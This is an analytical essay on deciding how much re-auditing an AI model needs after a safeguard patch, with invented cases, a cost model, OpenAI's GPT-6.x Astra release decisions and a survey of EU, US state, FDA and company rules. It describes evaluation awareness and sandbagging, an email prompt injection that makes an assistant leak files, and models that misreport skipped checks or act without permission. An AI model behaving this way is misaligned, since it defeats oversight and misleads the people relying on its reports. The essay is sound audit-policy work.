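But a flaw that affects many subjects can have a simple cause. A mistake in how a system's parts are connected, like the one in Anthropic's early classifier system, could affect every subject at once. Once the developer has corrected it, a short test in each subject may be enough.

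The developer should therefore find out which part failed before choosing the scope. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reproducing a failure across the model, software, outside services and infrastructure, and recording any interactions that nobody could test. If the cause remains unclear, it is safer to assume that the weakness is general.

#### 4. Have capabilities, tools or users changed?

Auditors may have judged a jailbreak tolerable because the model could only write text. That judgement no longer holds once the model can run code or send email. A change of users matters too, because a safeguard that was adequate for 50 vetted companies may be too weak for the public.

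Ideally, the developer would check each new tool when adding it, leaving nothing extra to do at the time of the patch. Otherwise, the patch may be the first time since the audit that anyone compares the live product with the audited configuration, and skipping the check would leave any existing gap open. Requiring the check at that point can seem unfair, because a developer that fixes a flaw must do checks unrelated to the fix, while one that ignores the flaw avoids them.

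#### 5. How many small patches have accumulated?

Lee and colleagues describe safety arguments that compare each new version with the one before. If the developer accepts a loss of up to half a percentage point per patch on a refusal test, ten patches can each pass while the total loss reaches five points. The developer therefore needs to compare each version with the audited configuration as well as with the previous version.

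A test also becomes less informative when developers reuse it to guide patches. *Who Improves the Robot?* points out that evaluators who repeatedly select among updates need to control for statistical error, and that results used to guide changes can't also serve as an untouched final check. After ten patches that the developer adjusted to pass the same test, a good score is much weaker evidence than it was after the first.

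Counting changes is a crude measure, though. If one classifier has been updated ten times, a good test of the latest version covers all ten updates, and a single round of retraining could matter more than all of them. It's better to add up the estimated risk from each change, as in the cost test below, and to set an expiry date for the audit in case those estimates are too low.

#### 6. Can the auditor see what changed?

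An auditor who has both versions and a list of changes can rule out effects on most of the system, but not on any of it if told only that "safeguards have improved." Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that access varies greatly. A company's own staff can usually inspect everything and trusted outside auditors can inspect some of it, but independent researchers can typically only send inputs and study the outputs.

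A bigger audit is a poor substitute for more access, because auditors who can only send prompts will collect more of the same limited evidence. However, developers have a legitimate reason to keep details of a new classifier secret, since those details could help attackers get around it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises or in a secure computing environment. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as in other kinds of auditing. For a patch, that means assuming the hidden parts changed. If the developer can't provide access because another company supplies the component, Owotogbe and colleagues say the auditor should state how this limits the conclusion.

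#### 7. Does the model behave differently when tested?

A test result is useful only if the model behaves much the same way in real use. It may not if the model recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or deliberately performs below its ability (sandbagging). If either has distorted the audit, a targeted re-test will probably have the same problem, even if the patch seems to work.

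Requiring a full audit after every patch for any model that shows evaluation awareness would be impractical, mainly because many leading models show it. Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Awareness also isn't proof of bad conduct, since a model can recognise a test and still behave normally.

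More useful triggers are a clear gap between the model's behaviour in tests and in real use, or a marked rise since the last audit in its awareness of being tested. OpenAI recommended tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But those September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model earns rewards for good results, not deployed models.

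A full audit helps here only if it includes different kinds of evidence. Auditors can examine records of real use, build tests that closely resemble customers' work, compare the model's internal calculations, and study a version without its safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show. OpenAI also uses tools to monitor all outside use of the model for signs of misaligned behaviour.

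### Three invented cases

| | Phishing in Portuguese | Stranger's email | Skipped checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | No | No | Yes |
| Audit disproved or methods inadequate | No | Conclusion disproved | Both |
| Several kinds of harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities, tools or users changed | No | New email tool | No |
| Patches since the audit | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Auditor can see the change | Yes | Yes | Partly |
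| Different behaviour in tests | No | No | Probably |
| Scope | Targeted re-test | Partial re-audit | Full audit |

#### A gap in one language

A public chatbot's classifier is supposed to block requests for phishing emails, but a user reports a technique that gets past it in Portuguese. In March, auditors tested several languages, but not Portuguese, and predicted narrow failures like this one.

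The developer retrains the classifier and confirms that nothing else has changed. The technique doesn't work on requests about malware or weapons. A targeted re-test is therefore enough. It includes many attempts in Portuguese, some new variants, and ordinary business emails to check for false positives.

The hardest question is whether the audit's methods were at fault. The method included testing more languages, so a larger sample would probably have found the gap. The developer checks this by adding six other languages to the re-test. If the new classifier also fails in three of them, the weakness extends beyond Portuguese, and the developer has to do a partial re-audit of everything the classifier protects.

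#### An assistant that obeys a stranger

When auditors examined an AI office assistant, it could read only internal documents, and they concluded that outsiders couldn't control it. The developer has since connected it to email, and a researcher has shown that a message from a stranger can make the assistant forward private files.

The developer retrains the filter that screens incoming text, and requires the user's approval before the assistant sends anything. A targeted re-test might confirm that private files no longer leave the company, but it could easily miss that a similar message makes the assistant delete files, which doesn't require approval.

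The partial re-audit should therefore cover every claim that depended on the assistant ignoring outsiders, including claims about deletions, purchases and changes to shared documents. It should also cover the monitoring that failed to detect the problem. The auditors don't need to repeat the assessment of the model's biology knowledge.

The developer could argue that the approval step makes most of this unnecessary, because it prevents harm whatever the model tries to do. That argument is strong when the action is sending files, provided users read the requests before approving them. It doesn't apply to actions the assistant can take without approval.

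#### An agent that misreports its work

A company's most capable model carries out long software projects. Customers' records show that in 3% of these projects, the model claims to have run checks that it skipped. The audit had found this in 0.1% of tests, most of which were short and easy to recognise as tests. Two customers had complained months earlier, but the company had closed both reports.

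The developer retrains the model, which is the eleventh patch since the audit. The gap could mean that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, or that the problem appears mainly in long projects. Auditors can check by giving the model long test projects that look like real ones. If the rate is again about 3%, length probably explains the gap.

A full audit is justified either way, because the audit relied mostly on short tests and the patch changed the weights. Staff rely partly on the model's own account of its work, so false reports also affect the evidence for many other claims, including those about monitoring. The closed complaints are a reason to examine the company's procedures too, and a partial re-audit of the model could leave those out.

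### When a full audit pays for itself

A simple cost test can help with cases that the seven questions don't settle. A full audit is worth paying for if:

p × d × L > C + D

Here *p* is the chance of a serious problem that the smaller test would miss, *d* is the chance that the full audit would find it in time, and *L* is the loss that finding it in time would prevent. *C* is the extra cost of the audit, and *D* is the cost of any delay.

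Suppose *d* is 0.5, *L* is $300 million, *C* is $2 million and *D* is $1 million. These figures are illustrative. The audit breaks even when:

p = (2 + 1)/(0.5 × 300) = 0.02

The developer should therefore pay for the audit if it thinks the chance of a missed problem is above 2%. Suppose each small patch has a 0.4% chance of introducing such a problem. The expected benefit of auditing after one patch is only $0.6 million, much less than the $3 million cost. After ten patches, if the chances are independent, the total is:

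1 − 0.996¹⁰ ≈ 0.039

At 3.9%, the expected benefit is about $5.9 million. The audit would already have been worthwhile after the sixth patch, even though no single patch justified an audit.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss:

| Loss averted (L) | Chance of a missed problem at which the audit breaks even | Patches needed to reach it, at 0.4% each |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 20% | 56 |
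| $100 million | 6% | 16 |
| $300 million | 2% | 6 |
| $1 billion | 0.6% | 2 |
| $3 billion | 0.2% | 1 |

Nobody can estimate the damage from a rare AI failure to within a factor of ten, so the calculation can't settle a close case. It's more useful for exposing the assumptions behind a decision, so that outsiders can challenge them. On these figures, a company that refuses a full audit after ten patches is assuming either that the possible loss is less than about $153 million or that one of the other numbers is wrong.

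Whose losses are counted may matter more than how precise any estimate is. The developer pays for the audit and the delay, but the public may suffer most of the damage. If the developer would bear only a tenth of a $300 million loss, its own break-even point rises from 2% to 20%. A developer can therefore calculate correctly and still skip an audit that would benefit society. This is the best argument for letting someone else set the audit triggers, as some laws and codes do.

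The developer should also check the value of *d*. If the full audit would mostly repeat methods that have already failed, *d* might be 0.1 instead of 0.5, which raises the break-even point to 10%. The developer should then improve the methods before buying more testing.

If a partial re-audit finds half of the serious problems that a targeted re-test misses, the chance that one remains after ten patches falls from 3.9% to just under 2%, and a full audit is no longer quite worth its cost. In many cases it may be best to do the partial re-audit first and go on to a full audit only if the results are bad. Owotogbe and colleagues say a developer that can't afford the wider tests should limit its conclusion to what it assessed.

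### Patching first and auditing afterwards

Long, expensive audits could discourage the repairs they are meant to check. A developer facing a $3 million bill and weeks of delay might leave a flaw open, describe a major change as minor, or choose a weak patch that doesn't trigger an audit. Vadlamani and colleagues note that developers have to correct deployed models on deadlines too short to retrain a whole model. Developers could not meet those deadlines if every correction first required a long audit.

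The developer can avoid most of this problem by releasing the patch after a targeted re-test and doing the larger audit afterwards. This fits the certificates that Brundage and colleagues propose, which are flagged or downgraded after a change, pending review. Customers get the repair without waiting for the larger audit and can see that the wider assessment is out of date.

Auditing later has a cost, because a serious problem may cause harm before the auditors find it. Suppose patching first saves the whole $1 million cost of delay but lowers *d* from 0.5 to 0.4. If *p* is 2% and the possible loss is $300 million, the expected cost of the later audit is:

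0.02 × (0.5 − 0.4) × $300 million = $0.6 million

Patching first is therefore the better choice. If the possible loss were $3 billion, the expected cost would be $6 million, and the developer should wait unless the delay would also be much more expensive. Meanwhile, it can keep the risky feature off or limit the model to trusted users.

A promise to audit later is easy to break, especially once customers depend on the patched version. Before releasing the patch, the developer should set a date for the audit, decide which results would make it withdraw the patch, and keep a safe earlier configuration ready if it has one. The flaw should also trigger an audit even if the developer doesn't patch it, because otherwise the developer could avoid an audit by leaving a universal jailbreak open.

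### The model OpenAI decided not to release

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users. The Wall Street Journal's account, in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, says the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or turned to outside tools that might be unsafe. It had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult.

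The decision was easier than one about a deployed model because nobody outside OpenAI depended on GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lost the benefits of a better product for a while, but waiting didn't expose the public to an unpatched model.

Suppose the same test results had come from a patch for a serious jailbreak in a live product. OpenAI would have had to choose between leaving the jailbreak open, accepting the new regressions, or restricting the product until it could fix both. Results that justify cancelling a launch may therefore not justify withholding a patch.

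OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after cancelling the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI also said it had introduced safety cases, which its September guidelines had called an "aspirational north star".

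### What OpenAI tested before GPT-6.2 Astra

A new model with new capabilities calls for a full audit under the seven questions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work, and 5.2 points higher on a test of multistep professional work. The blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes and summarises the safety tests in OpenAI's system card:

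| Area | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, UK AISI and the security firm Irregular | OpenAI's Critical threshold reached; UK AISI placed the model at the frontier, but Irregular found no improvement on GPT-6 Astra |
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI, SecureBio and Sequitur Research | OpenAI's High threshold reached; outside results disagreed about how much the model had improved |
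| AI self-improvement | OpenAI | High threshold reached, the first time for a model OpenAI had released |
| Alignment | OpenAI | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | OpenAI | Regressions found; OpenAI then adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests |
| Evaluation awareness | OpenAI | More signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra |

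The self-improvement tests included finding out why research experiments had failed, writing faster code for OpenAI's chips, and reducing the time to train a small language model. OpenAI planned to limit the version with fewer cyber refusals to a smaller group of approved users.

This is much broader than a targeted re-test and covers most of what a full audit would examine in the model itself. The outside tests Mowshowitz describes concern biology and hacking, so outsiders must still rely largely on OpenAI's account of its own procedures.

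OpenAI found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks and then changed its refusals, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial repair. Any test from before that change examined a different configuration, so a reader of the results would need to know which tests OpenAI and the outside teams ran afterwards.

The biology results are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. The tests may also just have measured different skills, which would fit the mix of gains and losses that SecureBio found. Since the model showed more evaluation awareness than its predecessor, running the same tests again wouldn't settle the question.

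OpenAI has a clearer result for one safeguard, which hides its models' step-by-step reasoning from users, partly because another developer could use that reasoning to train a powerful model without the same protections. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers adapted their attempts to extract this reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the test can't separate their effects. The result is good evidence about this protection, but it doesn't measure resistance to other jailbreaks, which had worsened in GPT-6.2 Astra.

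GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to omit known obstacles also resembles one of the reasons OpenAI gave for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may have had a much milder form of the problem, but the descriptions alone don't show that. OpenAI could make the two decisions easier to compare by publishing both models' scores on the same honesty tests and the minimum score it required for release.

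## What laws, codes and company policies require after a change

Developers have a reason to audit too little, so it matters whether anyone else decides when they must audit. None of the main laws, codes and company frameworks automatically requires a full audit when a single vulnerability is found. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because it requires a renewed risk assessment when a flaw seriously undermines the developer's reasons for releasing a model. American state laws mostly require developers to publish information, report disasters and follow their own rules.

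A hypothetical case helps compare these laws, codes and policies. A researcher finds a universal jailbreak of a public model's biology safeguards and reports it privately. Nobody has used it to cause harm. The developer retrains a classifier but does not change the model's weights.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to do this. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the Code as voluntary, and the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies may show in other ways that they meet the Act's binding duties. The Commission gained the power to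 enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

#### When a developer has to reassess

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It explains its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

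The company has to update the report and repeat the process if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include:

- a condition that the company itself had listed as invalidating its justification
- a material change in the model's abilities, tendencies or tools, for instance through further training
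- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier tests or risk assessment were materially inaccurate

The hypothetical jailbreak could fit several of these. The Code defines a near miss as a case where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A jailbreak found by a researcher might qualify, although the developer could argue that nobody came close to causing harm.

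Every Model Report has to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A developer that listed "a universal jailbreak of the biology safeguards" has set itself a clear trigger, while one that wrote "a significant deterioration in safeguards" can still debate what counts as significant.

Under the Code, the renewed process is a full assessment, but the company doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate, so in practice the process is often closer to a partial re-audit. After the hypothetical jailbreak, the developer could probably keep its earlier tests of the model's hacking ability and redo most of the biology assessment.

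In the new tests, testers must still match the skill of likely attackers and reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities. The more the company's conclusion depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must also take part, unless the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

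The Model Report must include all relevant results, but it needs only five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, which is far too few for a prompt-by-prompt comparison after a patch.

#### Whether the patch can go out first

The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for an update that follows a discovery, with no fixed number of days. But if a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must finish the whole process before releasing the change.

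In the invented case, the developer can probably release the new classifier right away, because the jailbreak, not the patch, triggered the update. If it had retrained the main model and materially changed the model's abilities or tendencies, it would have had to finish the assessment before releasing it. Twenty business days is a long time to leave a serious jailbreak open, but the developer can restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it must take such measures before continuing.

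After confirming an updated report, the company has five business days to give it to the AI Office. The company can take up to 15 more business days if the office thinks the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim report.

Companies also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which helps catch small patches that have accumulated. They can skip this if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances (such as its access to tools) haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. The exception for unchanged models doesn't mention safeguards, so a developer might skip the six-month update for a model whose classifiers have become less effective. A material weakness would still trigger an update under the general rule.

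#### Checks between full assessments

The Code also requires lighter evaluations at points that each company chooses, based for example on the time since the last test, wider access or new tools. These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the standard for full assessments. A company could sensibly choose to run them after every safeguard patch, but the Code doesn't require it.

After release, the company has to monitor the model, for example through bug bounties, user reports and searches of public forums. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If monitoring or a light evaluation finds a problem, the company widens the assessment or repeats the full process.

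Companies can't retaliate against these evaluators for good-faith testing, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. They can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. These terms are much looser than the secrecy agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons bounties, but it isn't clear that the Code protects people in those programmes.

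The Code also requires each company to review its Framework, a written account of how it manages systemic risk, every 12 months. The company must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework, or its compliance with it, has become materially inadequate. The Code's examples of when this applies include safeguards that have become "materially less effective". The review covers whether the company's procedures are suitable and whether staff followed them, so it could reveal problems that no test of the model would find, such as ignored reports.

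One flaw can also affect the assessments of other models. A company may skip some assessment steps for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". If the invented jailbreak gave the company good reason to doubt the reference model, it would have six months to find another reference model or complete the skipped steps.

#### Incident deadlines

The Code's strictest deadlines apply after a model has contributed to harm, or probably has. They run from the day the company learns of the model's involvement:

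| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In the final report, the company analyzes the causes, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

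The hypothetical developer does not have to file an incident report, because the jailbreak harmed nobody. The deadlines are for notifying the authorities, so a company could meet all of them and still have weeks of testing to do.

### The AI Act's "substantial modification"

The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, don't apply yet. Once they do, a provider will have to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market and again after a substantial modification.

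Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Discovering a flaw doesn't change the system, so it can't trigger a new assessment. But if the flaw gives the provider reason to think that the system no longer complies, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

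Suppose a company retrains its applicant-screening model to ignore instructions hidden in a CV. Retraining could affect the model's accuracy and cybersecurity, which are both covered by the Act's requirements. If the company didn't plan for the change and its testing shows that compliance is in doubt, it needs a new assessment. The provider does this assessment itself for most kinds of high-risk system, but some biometric systems and regulated products need an outside body.

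#### Modified general-purpose models

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also cover when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it. The main test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. When the original developer patches its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, so the developer's existing duties continue.

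The threshold is a workable way to assign responsibility but a poor guide to safety. Training a model on a few dozen harmful examples can undo its refusals and takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it originally, so a company could do this without becoming the model's provider under this test.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on another developer's model.

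#### The developer decides what is substantial

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outsiders' involvement. It can include all of this in the system card.

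The law requires each large developer to explain in a published framework how it decides whether a model has been "substantially modified", a term the law doesn't define. The invented developer might conclude that adding a new classifier doesn't modify the model, since the weights are the same. Large developers must also describe how they assess whether their safeguards are adequate, but only as part of decisions to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law sets no separate deadline for reassessment after a safeguard fails.

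A large developer must, however, follow the framework it publishes, and can't make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If its framework promises a re-test within 30 days of any universal jailbreak, it is legally required to run that re-test. This is a strength of the law, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

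New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) uses nearly the same wording. It requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they decide that a model has changed substantially. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator make rules. That office might eventually set a clearer standard. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

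#### A jailbreak alone isn't an incident

All three states require developers to report critical safety incidents, which fall into four groups:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

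Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed, and it concerns the model's conduct, so a private report of a jailbreak doesn't qualify. The earlier example of an agent that claimed to have run checks it had skipped probably wouldn't either, unless the agent was deceiving the developer to escape control and the risk was catastrophic.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight, so a jailbreak that helps a person hack a company step by step wouldn't meet that part of the definition.

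The states also exclude risks posed by information that people can already find in much the same form outside foundation models, such as in a textbook. A comparison with other models, like the one Anthropic made for Fable 5, therefore wouldn't qualify a developer for this exclusion.

California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

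#### Illinois's annual audits

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires an independent audit, unlike the California and New York laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the rest of it as closely tracking those two laws. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

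This audit is much narrower than a full audit of a model. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to check whether the developer has substantially complied with the bill's rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls and explains any material departures from the rules. These provisions don't require the auditor to attack the model or measure what it can do.

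The audit could still be useful after a patch, because the developer has to comply with its own framework. If the framework commits the developer to reassessing its biology safeguards after a universal jailbreak, the auditor can ask for evidence of the reassessment. But the audit happens on a fixed schedule, so if a developer mishandled a jailbreak in February, the auditor might not examine its response until the following January.

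The bill has sensible protections for the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets whatever access is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the developer can insist on review at its own premises and forbid copying. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

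Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists Illinois's maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has the same limits, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the earlier cost example, a full audit and its delay cost $3 million. A company that considered only the fine for a first violation would save money by skipping the audit, even if its framework had promised one. But lost customers, lawsuits or a government order could cost it far more.

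### The federal vulnerability clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order doesn't make safety tests mandatory. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the order seeks access to advanced models, with their developers' permission, for a 30-day government review.

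The order also provides for a clearinghouse where AI companies and federal agencies can work together on vulnerabilities. It appears to be meant for fixing software flaws rather than reporting jailbreaks. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes it as a way to identify and fix software vulnerabilities. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* refers to vulnerabilities that new AI models may identify. For example, if an AI model finds a flaw in a web browser, the clearinghouse could help the browser's maker fix it. These descriptions don't include a duty to re-test a model after someone gets past its safeguards.

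Even under the voluntary approach, a developer can't assume that the government will act only on triggers it has published. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 offline.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a way to avoid a new review after every update. The maker of an AI-enabled device can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

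1. a description of the changes the maker expects to make
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results each change has to achieve
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control the risks

Suppose a program looks for signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 90% of cases in a fresh test set. If the retrained version does so and meets the plan's other conditions, the maker can release it without another submission. The plan doesn't cover releasing a version that finds only 87% of cases, or one changed to detect lung cancer.

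The AI Act contains a similar idea, since a change that the provider planned for in the original conformity assessment isn't a substantial modification.

#### Would this suit general-purpose models?

It would suit classifier patches quite well. Developers make them often and in much the same way each time, and the results are measurable. A plan for the invented biology classifier could let the developer retrain it without a wider assessment on these conditions:

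- The main model's weights, tools and access rules stay the same.
- None of at least 299 new and varied attacks succeeds.
- The classifier blocks no more than 0.3% of harmless requests.
- The new version does at least as well as the audited one, not only as well as the version before it.
- The plan expires after six months, or as soon as somebody finds a universal jailbreak.

Under this plan, the developer could fix a narrow jailbreak within days, and an outsider could check afterwards that the developer had kept to the conditions. The universal jailbreak in the invented case would end the plan. The developer could still release an emergency patch, but it would then have to re-examine everything the classifier protects.

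The idea works much less well for retraining the main model. A device maker can test an X-ray program on the task it performs, but a general-purpose model has no complete list of tasks, so a plan can't name every behaviour that retraining might change. A plan could allow very small changes to the weights after a broad set of regression tests, but those tests might take almost as much work as the assessment the plan was meant to avoid.

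Attackers are another difficulty because, unlike pneumonia, they study the software and adapt to it. A plan should therefore fix the method and the pass mark but require new attacks each time.

Someone also has to approve the plan. The FDA can refuse to allow a device onto the market, but no US agency has a general power to approve AI models before release. In Europe, the AI Office receives Model Reports, but the Code doesn't make release depend on its approval. Until a regulator has that role, a developer could ask its outside auditor to approve the plan during the main audit. The auditor would at least have agreed to the plan's limits before the developer knew which patch it wanted to release.

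### What the companies promise

Company frameworks are voluntary, and companies rewrite them often, so the date of each edition matters.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the most direct rule about failed safeguards. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its deployed safeguards aren't working as expected, it has committed to check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. The framework also covers significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, if the earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's own staff make these judgements, and the review of safeguards doesn't have to extend to the rest of the model.

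Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 relies on safety cases for models that reach certain levels of dangerous capability. The company commits to keeping the safeguards and the safety case up to date after release, but sets no deadline for updates. It may make them, for instance, when its testers come up with new attacks or its view of the threats changes.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment once a model had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. The February 2026 rewrite relies instead on Risk Reports, which Anthropic planned to publish every three to six months. Regular reports should catch the combined effect of many patches, but if a jailbreak is found the day after one report, the next could be months away. Anthropic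 also promised to act immediately against the most severe jailbreaks, but only to contain and repair the flaw, not to reassess the model.

California's SB 53 can make such promises enforceable, but only if they appear in the framework that the company publishes to comply with it. A company can publish one document for the law and keep its more ambitious promises in another, as Anthropic has done. A single document could also serve several purposes. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws on both the EU Code and SB 53 and includes a section on updating Model Reports. A developer could add a short rule on failed safeguards to that section, stating which flaws require reassessment, the deadline, and who decides how much to re-test.

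### The rules compared

| Instrument | Does it bind? | What triggers renewed work | What somebody has to do | Deadline | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it bind | Material damage to the justification for accepting the risks; six months for the most capable models | The developer reassesses the risks, usually with outside evaluators | Before release for a deliberate change; otherwise a reasonable time | Whether the damage is material, and which old evidence still holds |
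| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, once the duties apply | A substantial modification | The provider, or an outside body for some systems, repeats the conformity assessment | Before the provider supplies the changed system | Which changes to plan for in advance |
| Commission guidelines on modified models | Not in themselves; they explain binding duties | Another company's modification uses over a third of the original computing power | That company takes on a provider's duties | When it becomes the provider | How to modify the model below the threshold |
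| California SB 53 | Yes | A new or substantially modified model | The developer publishes a report; large ones summarise their risk assessments | By the day of deployment | What counts as substantial |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | As in California | As in California | By the day of deployment | What counts as substantial, unless state rules narrow it |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 2027, with audits from 2028 | As in California, plus the calendar | As in California, plus an outside audit of compliance | By the day of deployment; audits every year | What counts as substantial |
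| Executive Order 14409 | Model access is voluntary | No known trigger after a patch | Agencies and companies share information about software flaws | None known for patches | Whether to give the government access |
| FDA change plans | The plan is optional, but its limits bind | A significant change outside the plan | The maker applies to the FDA again | Before marketing the changed device | Which changes to propose |
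| OpenAI, April 2025 | Voluntary | Evidence that safeguards aren't working | OpenAI reviews the safeguards | None fixed | How far the review extends |
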